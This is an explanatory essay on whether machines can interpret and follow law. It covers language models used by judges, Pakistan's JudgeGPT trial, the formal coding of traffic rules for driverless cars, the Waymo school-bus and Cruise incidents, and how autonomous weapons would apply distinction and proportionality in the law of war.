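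Critics doubt that a model's answer is good evidence of what a legal text means. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) calls the method "Potemkin interpretation", "an attractive facade with nothing behind it". It argues that anyone can put words on a page, and that supporters have not explained what would make a model's words a legitimate legal interpretation. This is easy to overlook because the text is fluent. If a model had replied in broken English that a trampoline was landscaping, fewer people would have thought the reply worth citing, though it would have been no worse as evidence.

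The objection in *Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) would apply even to an accurate model. A judge who adopts the model's answer replaces their own decision about what the law is with a prediction of what many people would say, including whatever biases those people have. Pruss and Allen consider this politically illegitimate because it removes human discretion.

Their argument is strong against a judge who treats the model's answer as final. It is weaker against Newsom, who did not. A judge who follows a dictionary also relies on other people's usage. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?* describes a discussion at which Newsom said that AIs are "already lawyering", while the panel agreed that language models should not be the final arbiter of a dispute. But an observer can't easily tell how much weight a judge gave to the model's answer. In February 2026 the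 appeals court for the Fifth Circuit commented on a trial judge who had told a newspaper that he used AI on a Texas election case, though the court was not certain that this was the case on appeal. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) quotes the court's warning, borrowed from a senator, that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment".

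Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* reports that 60 per cent of 112 federal judges surveyed had used AI in their judicial work, but only 17 per cent used it weekly and 5 per cent daily.

### Asking the question differently

Newsom returned to the subject a few months after *Snell*, in *United States v. Deleon*, where the court had to decide whether a robber who points a gun at a cashier has "physically restrained" him. Newsom asked three models what the phrase means, ten times each. The answers varied slightly in wording and length but gave the same core meaning. He found this reassuring, since people also describe a word's meaning in slightly different ways.

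Researchers have found larger variations on harder questions. In 2025 Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme took 500 legal disputes from real cases and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win. All three sometimes gave a different answer when asked exactly the same question again, even with the randomness in their word choice set as low as possible. The same year, Jonathan Choi varied the wording of his questions and concluded that models' judgements about legal meaning were highly sensitive to both the phrasing and the choice of model. The models in these studies are now old, and GPT-5's consistency on the accident case may mean that newer ones are more consistent, or only that the case had a clear answer.

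The effect of wording on a model's answers matters more in court than in a laboratory, because a lawyer could try fifty wordings of a question and show the judge only the one that produced a favorable answer. A court could reduce the problem by requiring both sides to agree on the wording beforehand, but it would then have to settle their disputes about it.

Coan and Surden (2025) examined the use of language models to interpret the American constitution, and found the results highly sensitive both to the prompt and to objections the user raised afterwards. A judge has to tell the model whether to look for the original meaning of the text or for the reading that works best now, and constitutional lawyers disagree about which to use. Coan and Surden do not want judges to avoid the tools altogether, but argue that a judge who uses one must still choose between theories.

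The choice of model can matter even more than the wording. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner and Krzus (2025) gave different models the same stories about someone who would gain by breaking a contract and paying compensation. The rate at which a model advised breaking the contract ranged from 3.9 to 100 per cent. When the contract fixed the compensation in advance, the models advised breaking it 8.9 percentage points more often on average. Instructing models to act as an attorney made some model families more likely to advise breaking the contract and others less likely. Rizner and Krzus conclude that a court or company that buys such a system is, intentionally or not, choosing a philosophy of contract law.

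### Rules written for AI

Some of the rules that models read are principles that companies write in ordinary English to govern the models' own conduct. One such principle is the instruction to minimise existential risks, which all five models in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* read broadly. The paper, by Luxi He and colleagues, points out that AI companies mostly lack the means that courts have for dealing with ambiguous text. For example, a higher court can correct a lower one, and a legislature can amend a statute that judges keep reading differently.

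He and colleagues tried to imitate two of these safeguards. First, they had ambiguous principles revised until a panel of models disagreed less about how to apply them, much as an agency redrafts a regulation. Second, they told the models which method of interpretation to use, much as courts use traditional maxims to read statutes. They tested both on 5,000 conversations between users and chatbots, and each made the models' judgements more consistent.

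Before a draft rule takes effect, a traffic authority could use the same method to find the parts that models read differently. But as with the Australian coders who agreed on a common list of terms, agreement does not show that the shared reading is correct. Models trained on much the same text may also agree with one another more readily than with a judge.

### A trial with 1,559 judges

The largest test of a language model in a working court system took place in Pakistan, where about 2.26 million cases were pending in 2024. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built JudgeGPT, a chatbot for trial judges that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. When a judge asks a question, the system searches 128,292 judicial opinions and 943 statutes and gives the model the ten most relevant passages along with the question. The answer cites these passages in footnotes that the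 judge can open and check. This reduces the risk of invented cases, for which lawyers' chatbots have become notorious, but does not remove it.

The researchers divided 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judiciary, into three groups at random:

| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work |
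| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general |

The targeted course consisted of six ninety-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with assignments. It increased use of the tool about fourfold compared with the general course. It also shifted judges towards tasks such as improving and summarising text, and away from open-ended legal questions, where a wrong answer is harder to detect.

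Court records showed the number of resolved cases only by district, so the researchers compared districts that happened to have more judges in the targeted group with those that had fewer. A district with the median share of such judges resolved about 1,848 more cases a year than it would have without any, an increase of 6.3 per cent. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that each dollar spent on JudgeGPT saved about $38.50 in judges' salaries, or at least $10 on more cautious assumptions.

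Appeals fell slightly, which is an encouraging sign that the judges decided cases better, but people also fail to appeal because they are poor or tired of the dispute. The records stop in 2024, the year judges began to receive the tool, so there was little time for appeals to arrive. The researchers also collected roughly 4,000 opinions that judges had submitted through the courses. They had a GPT model compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the training, and it rated the later ones slightly better for judges with the tool. Because a model might prefer text that another model had helped to write, two experienced Pakistani lawyers also made the comparisons, without knowing which opinion came first. They agreed with the model about 71 per cent of the time, and with each other 73 per cent.

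That is a good result for the model as a measuring instrument, but it measures the quality of the written opinion, not whether the right person won. John Zeleznikow, a professor of law and technology quoted in *Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), accepts that the judges dealt with more cases more quickly, but says it is less clear that the quality of justice improved. According to the article, about a fifth of the judges' prompts went beyond research and drafting into what the researchers call substantive delegation. A judge can compare a summary of a ten-page precedent with the original, but has less to compare with the model's assessment of a case.

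### Cases without a file

The Pakistani judges heard witnesses and decided whom to believe before they used JudgeGPT. In the other experiments, the researchers supplied the facts in writing, so nobody had to establish where the accident happened or whether the photographs showed a trampoline. A car that consulted a language model about passing a van would first have to describe the scene. If its sensors missed a cyclist, the description would omit the cyclist, and the model could reason soundly from the wrong facts.

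Most tests that count errors use questions whose answers lawyers can agree on, because otherwise there would be nothing to mark against. When two lawyers agree only 73 per cent of the time on which of two opinions is better, a score of 100 per cent would mean little. But a machine will also have to act in situations where lawyers disagree.

None of these tests involved harm that a court could not at least partly repair, and such harm requires a much lower error rate than the tests could have established. If a model makes no mistakes in *n* independent test cases, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. After a thousand correct answers, the error rate could still be about 0.3 per cent, and a fleet that consulted the model a million times a day could get about 3,000 wrong answers daily. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers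 would need about three million correct answers and no errors. The test cases would also have to resemble those the fleet meets, so testers could not simply repeat one accident three million times.

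## Traffic law for driverless cars

Traffic law is one of the easier parts of the law to write as a program. Prakken explained why in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, using the Dutch rules, which resemble those of other European countries. Strangers on a road have to coordinate within seconds, so the rules must be clear. There are fewer of them than in tax or social security law, and legislators seldom change them. They rarely depend on what a driver was thinking. Most of them state what a driver must do in a given situation, whereas ordinary criminal law consists mostly of prohibitions.

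### The terms that stay open

Some terms in Dutch traffic law are still vague. For example, drivers must keep right "as much as possible" and must not make unnecessary noise. They must also stop at a yellow light unless they are so close that stopping is "not reasonably possible".

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when the light turns yellow, and takes one second to react. If it then brakes firmly, at 5 metres per second squared (m/s²), it needs about 33 metres in total to stop. In something close to an emergency stop, at 8 m/s², it needs about 26. If the car is 30 metres from the line, it can stop, but only by braking hard enough to alarm its passengers and perhaps the driver behind. An engineer can calculate these distances, but someone still has to decide whether braking that hard is reasonable.

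The vaguest provision is Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act, which forbids anyone to behave in a way that causes or may cause danger on the road, or that impedes or may impede traffic. According to Prakken, it covers dangerous behaviour that no specific rule mentions, and it makes an exception to a specific rule when following that rule would be dangerous or obstructive. It prevails in such conflicts because it is part of a statute, while most of the specific rules are in lower-ranking regulations. So even after a car has identified the right specific rule, it has to check whether obeying that rule would cause danger or hold up traffic.

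Californian police stopped a Google car for driving at 24 mph. The car had obeyed the speed limit, but Prakken thinks it would have broken Article 5 in the Netherlands. A speed limit forbids driving above a certain speed, but it does not permit every lower speed.

Dutch liability law requires more care than the traffic rules do. If a motor vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, its owner must generally pay unless the accident was due to *force majeure* (roughly, an event for which the driver was in no way to blame). Courts seldom accept this defence, and almost never when the victim is under fourteen. They expect drivers to anticipate other people's mistakes, and one court remarked that cyclists without lights are not unusual at night in a city like Amsterdam. A car could therefore obey every traffic regulation and its owner could still be liable if it hit a cyclist without lights.

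### When traffic rules conflict

Waymo's engineers had to decide for themselves whether the double line or the duty not to obstruct traffic came first. Dutch legislators settled many such conflicts in advance:

| Conflict | What prevails |
|---|---|
| An officer's instruction and a sign or rule | The officer's instruction |
| A traffic sign and a general rule | The sign |
| A temporary sign and a permanent one | The temporary sign |
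| A traffic light and a sign about giving way | The light |
| Two speed limits | The lower limit |

A programmer can express these rankings in defeasible logic, and Prakken considers this part of the problem essentially solved. Courts have filled some of the remaining gaps. In 2002, for example, the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that drivers making special manoeuvres, such as reversing or changing lanes, must give way regardless of the other priority rules.

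British drivers follow a similar order, but the Highway Code leaves it implicit. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (Collenette, Dennis and Fisher, 2022) analyses all 307 of the code's rules and presents a program that advises a car on them. The car sends the program its beliefs about the road and its intended actions. The program returns a list of actions, marked "must" if the rule has legal backing and "should" if it is advice. It does not resolve conflicts. Collenette and colleagues left the final decision to the car, partly because following the code to the letter can look strange. By their reading, one rule lets drivers leave their headlights off at night on a lit street, which would worry other road users.

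A single rule can contain one part that is easy to make computable and another that is hard. At a junction with a stop sign, British drivers must stop behind the line and then wait for a "safe gap" in the traffic. In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) wrote this and other junction rules in a restricted form of English that a computer can run. They found that phrases such as "take extra care" need additional rules to supply what a human driver already knows. They assumed that the car's sensors report the road correctly.

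### Three ways to build a law-abiding car

Prakken distinguishes three ways to make a car follow these rules. In what he calls regimentation, engineers design the car so that it cannot break the law, and check this before it drives. In the reasoning approach, the car has a model of the law and uses it to work out whether each action is legal. In the training approach, the car learns lawful driving from many examples, and engineers test the result.

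Each approach has a weakness. Engineers who rely on regimentation have to predict the situations the car will meet. A car that reasons about the law can handle ranked rules, but Prakken doubts that it could learn what "danger" means from Dutch court decisions, because they are too few and too inconsistent. Training doesn't guarantee that the car will obey the law. Prakken also argues that engineers need a formal version of the law under all three approaches, if only to check the car's behavior against it.

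*Road Traffic Law Adaptive Decision-making for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) combines the approaches. A trained program proposes a path for the car, and a separate program checks it against a coded law. If the path would break the law, a simpler rule-based planner takes over. Liu and colleagues tested this in simulation, partly on a lane reserved for the Beijing Winter Olympics that the trained program had no information about. The checker has to act early, because a car already rolling over the stop line cannot avoid crossing it. To look ahead, the checker relied on another module to predict correctly what other road users would do.

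For the vague terms, Prakken suggests that government and industry, perhaps with insurers, agree on standards for how cars should behave. A standard could describe a way of driving that nobody would call unnecessarily noisy, without completely defining "unnecessary noise". This approach is sensible and avoids much of the difficulty, but it works only if some practical behaviour is clearly lawful. A car behind a stopped van may break a rule whether it waits or crosses the line.

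Prakken accepts that a driverless car will sometimes break the law. He says its behaviour should be "rule-guided" and not "rule-governed", because the law is only one of the things that determine acceptable driving. He mentions drivers who slightly exceed the speed limit in a queue of cars doing the same, and drivers who change lanes where it is forbidden to pass a stationary vehicle when nothing is coming.

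Regulators do not always accept common violations. In 2022 Tesla recalled the driver-assistance software in nearly 54,000 cars because it could let them roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph when it detected nobody nearby. Many people drive like this, but Tesla had made the choice for every car with the feature. The American road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), treated the rolling stops as a safety defect.

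### One rule in temporal logic

To check a car against a rule, a computer needs the rule in a form that covers a stretch of time. Temporal logic provides this by adding operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, used it for German rules on roads with separate carriageways. One of the shortest forbids a driver who is being overtaken to speed up. For a car *i* and another car *j*, it becomes:

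```
□ ( right(i,j) ∧ near(i,j) ⇒ ¬acc(i) )
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □ | At every moment, the following holds |
| right(i,j) | Car *i* is to the right of car *j* |
| ∧ | And |
| near(i,j) | Car *i* is less than 3 metres from car *j* |
| ⇒ | If the left side is true, the right side must be true |
| ¬ | Not |
| acc(i) | Car *i* is accelerating at more than 0.5 m/s² |

Whenever a car is just to the right of another, it must not accelerate noticeably. A computer can check this at every moment of a recorded drive, using one number to define "just to the right" and another to define "noticeably". Neither number is in the statute, which says only that the driver must not increase speed.

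The formula misses some violations and prohibits some lawful driving. A driver could comply with it while accelerating at 0.4 m/s² for ten seconds, gaining about 14 km/h as someone tries to overtake. Since the formula does not require *j* to be moving faster than *i*, it also applies when *j* is standing in a traffic jam. A car in the right-hand lane could then be forbidden to pull away past *j*, although German law lets traffic on the right move faster when the road is busy. Someone has to notice this case before they can fix it by adding a condition about relative speed.

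Esterle and colleagues took some of their other numbers from courts. German drivers may overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed than the vehicle they are passing. A court had set this difference at 10 km/h for lorries, so the researchers used the same figure for cars. They found no official figure for "dense traffic" and chose eight or more vehicles within 20 metres.

They then checked recordings of human drivers. On a German merging road, drivers kept less than the coded safe distance about 8 per cent of the time. In both the German and the Chinese recordings, roughly a quarter of lane changes left too little room for the car behind. Either people often break these laws or the formulas are stricter than the police and courts. Either way, a car that obeyed the formulas would drive more cautiously than the people around it.

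A coder can also turn a permission into a duty without meaning to. Chinese law allows a car that has crossed the stop line to continue when the light turns yellow, but the coded version in *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) requires the car to be moving within two time steps. Another part of the coded version requires a car just short of the line to stop. It includes the car's distance from the line but not its speed, although whether the car can stop depends on both.

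Sun and colleagues used such formulas to search for violations by Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. In simulation, Apollo broke 14 of the 24 laws they had coded. Because the software was searching for violations, this result does not show how often Apollo breaks the law in normal traffic, and some of the violations may come from the way the laws were coded. But the method is useful for finding situations that engineers should examine. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) write in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* that coding an entire traffic code is so laborious that researchers often start with a part of it, such as motorway driving.

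### How far is a safe distance?

German drivers must stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, turned this kind of duty into a formula. They worked at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They presented it as one interpretation of the duty to take reasonable care. They wanted it to match how people understand the law, let cars drive without blocking traffic, and be simple enough for engineers to prove that a car follows it.

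For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe distance *d* is:

```
d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2·b) − u² / (2·B)
```

Here *v* is the speed of the car behind and *u* is the speed of the car in front. The car behind has a response time of *ρ*, during which it might accelerate at up to *a*. It will then brake at *b* or harder. *B* is the hardest braking assumed for the car in front. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

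The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car in front. Suppose both cars are doing 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h, with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s². Then:

*d* = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres (rounded).

This is almost exactly the two-second gap that the Highway Code recommends. If the gap becomes too short, the rear car must start braking once the response time ends and keep braking until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car doing this will never hit the car in front, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than *B*.

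The proof doesn't show what *B* should be. Only *B* varies in the next table. The last column gives the most cars that could pass in an hour if every car were five metres long and kept exactly the minimum distance.

| Hardest braking expected from the car in front | Safe distance | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 32 m | 1,940 |
| 8 m/s² | 40 m | 1,590 |
| 10 m/s² | 45 m | 1,430 |
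| No limit | 65 m | 1,020 |

With no limit on *B*, the car treats every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. That is the safest assumption, but it nearly halves the traffic the lane could carry with a limit of 6 m/s². Choosing *B* therefore means balancing safety against efficient traffic, the two purposes that Prakken finds behind Dutch traffic law.

The rear car's braking matters even more. If the calculation assumes it will brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, with *B* at 8, the safe distance falls from 40 metres to 22. But the car may not be able to brake that hard on a wet road, and harder braking is more dangerous for whoever is behind.

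These numbers also affect blame. Suppose a regulator sets *B* at 8, and the driver in front brakes at 10 to avoid a child. The car behind may then hit that driver even though it followed the model perfectly. A court might still find that a careful driver would have left more room, unless legislators had made the model binding. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should set the values, because the values determine what drivers may assume about one another. This seems right, but it means that someone must still judge what counts as reasonable care. The model reduces that judgement to a few numbers that people can see and argue about, which is an improvement on "sufficient distance".

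### Ranking the rules beside a stopped van

A distance formula does not help a car decide whether to cross a line. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe rulebooks, which they used at the driverless-car company nuTonomy to handle conflicts between rules. Each rule gives a score to every path the car could take, with zero for full compliance and higher scores for worse violations. Engineers then rank the rules. If they rank all of them, the car compares two paths on the highest-ranked rule that gives them different scores, and chooses the path with the lower score.

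A score can measure how badly the car breaks a rule. If every breach of the speed limit scored 1, a car that had to exceed the limit would get the same score whether it did so by a little or a lot. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring a breach by how long the car is over the limit, or by that time multiplied by the excess speed.

One of their examples is a stationary vehicle partly blocking the lane. The car has four possible paths:

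| Path | Blocked? | Crosses the line? | Too close to the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | Yes | No | Yes |
| Squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes |
| Cross the line and pass | No | Yes | No |
| Cross the line and pass more widely | No | Yes | No |

Both orderings put the rule against being blocked first, so waiting is the worst option. If the rule about keeping clear of the vehicle comes second and the rule about the line third, the car crosses the line. If those two rules are swapped, it squeezes past the vehicle. The lowest-ranked rule is to take the shorter path, which decides between the two ways of crossing the line.

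If a stopped van leaves no room to pass without crossing the line, the car crosses it under both rankings, as long as nothing is coming. To make the car wait, engineers would have to rank staying on its side of the line above getting past the van. The French regulations treated the car behind the furniture truck in roughly this way.

Under the British exception, a car may cross the line to pass a stationary vehicle, so an engineer in London can give that crossing a violation score of zero. In San Francisco, the crossing still counts as a violation, but the car crosses anyway to satisfy a higher-ranked rule. Even if both cars followed the same path, only the San Francisco company would have to explain why it had decided in advance to break the law.

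A strict ranking is also cruder than a sensible driver's judgement. If keeping clear of the van ranks above staying behind the line, the car will cross the line as far as needed to gain the last missing centimetre of clearance. Engineers can avoid this by giving the two rules equal rank and adding their scores, but they must then decide how many centimetres over the line are worth one centimetre of clearance.

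Censi and colleagues report that their own cars used about 15 rules, and estimate that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals". They argue that the ranking of rules on safety and liability should be set in national or global regulations, after a public debate, and not by engineers.

### What the law now requires

Legislators have mostly set general standards. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a car as self-driving if it can travel "safely" and "legally" without anyone controlling or monitoring it. Travelling legally means having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The act therefore does not require perfect obedience, but it gives no figure for the acceptable risk.

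The government must also publish a statement of safety principles. These must aim for driverless cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for safer roads overall. The first aim resembles the reasonable person standard in negligence law, except that regulators will apply it to a whole design before the car goes on sale. The government asked for evidence on the principles in 2025. It planned to allow pilot taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and to bring the rest of the system into force in the second half of 2027.

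Sartor and colleagues also argue that driverless cars should meet the standard of a careful human, so that other road users do not carry an extra burden. But the comparison is ambiguous, because a fleet could injure fewer people per mile than careful drivers do and still occasionally do something no careful driver would.

Amendments to Germany's Road Traffic Act that took effect in 2021 address the problem of the stopped van more specifically. A driverless car must be able to obey traffic law by itself within an approved area. If it could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must put itself in a state of minimal risk, which normally means stopping in the safest place available with its hazard lights on. It then proposes a manoeuvre to a human "technical supervisor", who can approve it remotely. The car must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger anyone. A driverless car behind the van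 in Germany would therefore need the supervisor's approval for the crossing, which Waymo's software can decide on by itself.

California's new notices of noncompliance carry no automatic fine, but they are useful because one car's violation may reveal a mistake in the software that all the cars share. The same legislation also helps cars obey officials, which is the top rule in the Dutch ranking. Emergency services can send a manufacturer an electronic message marking an area as closed, and the manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. These directions can reach a car even if it misreads a firefighter's gestures.

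### Stopped school buses

In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta met a school bus that had stopped to let children off, with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. According to NHTSA's summary, the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, near the children, and down its other side. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. Waymo said that the bus had been partly blocking a driveway the car was pulling out of, and that the lights and sign were not visible from there.

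Schools in Austin, Texas, then reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed their buses 19 times since the start of the school year. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars, which it had already updated. The schools reported more illegal passes afterwards.

The rule in question is precise and avoids the difficulties with "reasonable" and "danger". In Texas, a driver who meets a school bus with its signals on must stop before reaching it. The driver may not go on until the bus moves, the bus driver waves them through, or the signals go off. A programmer could write this as one line of temporal logic using "until". According to Waymo, the car in the Atlanta case lacked information that the rule depends on.

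A person can get such a fact wrong too. According to a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, a driverless car in Austin stopped in January 2026 and asked a remote worker whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove on.

Manas and colleagues describe an experimental system in which a language model looks up the relevant traffic law and advises the car. In their example, the model concludes that the car should stop for a school bus with flashing lights. This could help a car that detects the lights but lacks information about the local law, though it would not have helped in either of these cases.

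Waymo said that its cars had been involved in far fewer pedestrian injuries per mile than human drivers, and nobody reported an injury from the school bus incidents. These statistics help show whether the cars make roads safer overall, but they do not resolve the parents' complaint. The school bus rule exists so that a child can cross without having to judge whether each driver will stop.

The California company Cruise had a worse failure in October 2023, when a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of one of its cars. The driverless car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. In its recall report to NHTSA, Cruise said the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Moving out of traffic would have been reasonable after a minor impact, but not with a person under the car.

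### Unavoidable collisions

Much of the public discussion of driverless cars is about situations in which a car has to hit one person or another. In 2017, a German government ethics commission published 20 rules on automated driving that address them. Under the rules, manufacturers should design cars to prevent such situations. Where harm is unavoidable, the car must protect people before animals and property, and must not choose between people by age, sex or physical condition. The commission thought that a choice between one life and another depends too much on the actual situation to be standardised in advance. Germany's 2021 legislation also puts human life first and forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics.

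These rules leave some choices open. In one of Censi and colleagues' experiments, a car doing 34 km/h suddenly detects two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, both moving slowly towards it. One is in the car's own lane, facing the wrong way, and the other is correctly in the opposite lane. If the rulebook ranks all collisions equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more room to slow down. If avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault takes priority, it stays in its lane and hits the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. A manufacturer worried about lawsuits might prefer the second ranking despite the harder impact.

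Prakken thinks researchers should worry less about such dilemmas, because they hardly ever appear in Dutch case law. The closest case he found involved a driver who swerved and crashed into another car when a roe deer ran onto the road at night. The Dutch Supreme Court held that nobody could expect the driver to choose a real risk of serious injury to himself. Dutch courts spend much more time on whether a driver should have been careful enough to avoid the emergency.

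The experiment supports him. Censi and colleagues had to limit the car's braking to 3.5 m/s², less than half of what most cars can achieve on a dry road, to make the collision unavoidable. The car would have stopped about half a metre short with the same brakes if it had been travelling at 29 km/h instead of 34.

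## The law of war and autonomous weapons

German law requires driverless cars to put human life first when a collision is unavoidable. The law of war can't set the same priority, because it governs people who are trying to kill each other. It allows an attacker to fire a missile that will probably kill civilians, provided that the expected harm is not excessive compared with the expected military gain. A weapon that applied this law by itself would have to weigh deaths against military gains, which no traffic code requires of a car.

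The rules come mainly from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts two of its central principles, distinction and proportionality, as binding custom. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that a person activates an autonomous weapon, which then selects and attacks a target without needing anyone's approval.

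Autonomous weapons already exist. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, counts landmines as a crude example. Militaries also use more advanced ones against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present and under the supervision of a person who can intervene.

### What a sensor measures and what someone must judge

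An attacker has to apply three rules:

| Rule | What it requires | What a machine might measure | What someone must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction (Articles 48 and 51) | Attack only fighters and military objectives | Shape, heat, speed, radar signals | Whether this person is fighting, or this building is serving the enemy |
| Proportionality (Articles 51 and 57) | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive for the military advantage | Blast radius, number of people inside it | What destroying the target is worth, and how much harm is too much |
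| Precautions (Article 57) | Do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful | The weapons, angles and times available, and the likely harm from each | What is feasible, and how much delay or risk to accept |

Distinction is easiest when the target is equipment that only armed forces have. An autonomous weapon compares what its sensors detect with a "target profile", such as the radar signals of a type of warship, and a fishing boat is unlikely to match that profile. Machines still make mistakes with such targets. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq as an enemy missile, and its crew fired, killing both airmen.

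Other objects become military targets only because of how someone is using them. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. An army could lawfully attack the bus while it carries soldiers but not afterward, though its shape and heat would be the same in both cases.

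People are even harder to classify. Article 51 protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", but a man digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or clearing a drain. Another article forbids attacks on soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, but it can be hard to tell whether a wounded soldier is crawling towards his rifle or away from it.

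Better recognition software would help less than its accuracy suggests. Suppose a program correctly identifies 95 per cent of fighters and 95 per cent of civilians. In a town where 20 of every 1,000 adults are fighters, it would flag 19 of them as fighters, but also 49 of the 980 civilians. Almost three quarters of the people it flagged would be civilians. At 99 per cent accuracy, a third would still be civilians. The protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it doesn't specify how much doubt is enough, so a programmer would have to choose a percentage.

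Article 57 requires an attacker to call off a strike if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. A pilot can do this when a school bus drives into view. But according to the ICRC, someone who activates an autonomous weapon has to make sure beforehand that every strike it might carry out would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. Like a legislator, the commander has to settle cases in general terms before seeing them. There are fewer cases to foresee when the weapon is active for a shorter time and in an emptier area.

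### A rocket launcher beside a bakery

Suppose an enemy rocket launcher stands beside a bakery with ten civilians inside. A missile would have an 80 per cent chance of destroying the launcher and a 30 per cent chance of killing each civilian. Destroying the launcher would let the attacker's brigade cross a river six hours sooner.

The expected number of civilian deaths is 10 × 0.3 = 3, and the expected gain is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 hours. With good enough data, a machine could calculate both figures. It would then have to decide whether three deaths are "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", but the protocol doesn't specify how to weigh deaths against hours. The Hand formula avoids this problem by assuming that a court can express both sides in money.

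Converting the hours into lives would not settle the comparison. If crossing early would save five of the attacker's soldiers, the expected gain is four soldiers, against three civilians. But nothing in the protocol makes a soldier's life equal to a civilian's for this purpose, and lawyers dispute whether the safety of the attacker's own troops counts as a military advantage. The crossing might also matter for reasons other than casualties, such as cutting off an enemy retreat.

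The words "concrete and direct" exclude vague hopes, such as lowering the enemy's morale, but they do not settle how widely to look for the advantage. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the advantage meant the advantage from the attack as a whole, not only from isolated parts of it. If the launcher is the last obstacle to a large offensive, destroying it may be worth far more than six hours. A drone watching one street would have no information about the offensive unless somebody supplied it.

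The duty to take precautions complicates the choice. If the bakery closes at eight, waiting until then would reduce the expected deaths almost to zero, but the launcher might leave first. If the chance of that is one half, waiting also halves the expected gain, to 2.4 hours. A program can calculate this, but the commander still has to judge whether waiting is "feasible". Many states define "feasible" as practicable in the circumstances, taking account of humanitarian and military considerations, so the commander must again weigh the military gain against the expected deaths.

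### The reasonable commander

Courts have filled this gap by imagining a reasonable person, much as they do in negligence cases. Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo from 1992 to 1994. In 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted him over a campaign of sniping and shelling against civilians. To decide whether an attack was proportionate, the judges asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator", making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

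One of the attacks was on a football match in the suburb of Dobrinja in June 1993. Two shells hit a crowd of about 200 people, including many children and a significant number of soldiers. The judges held that the attack would have been unlawful even if the gunners had aimed at the soldiers, because the harm to such a crowd would clearly be excessive.

The test depends on what the commander knew or could have found out. A commander is not guilty of a crime for killing families sheltering in a cellar if nobody could have known they were there, but cannot escape blame by refusing to look at drone footage. It is less clear how the test applies to an autonomous weapon. If a commander launches one in the morning and it strikes in the afternoon, it may have detected people the commander did not know about. A court would have to decide whether to consider only the commander's knowledge at launch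 or also what the sensors recorded later.

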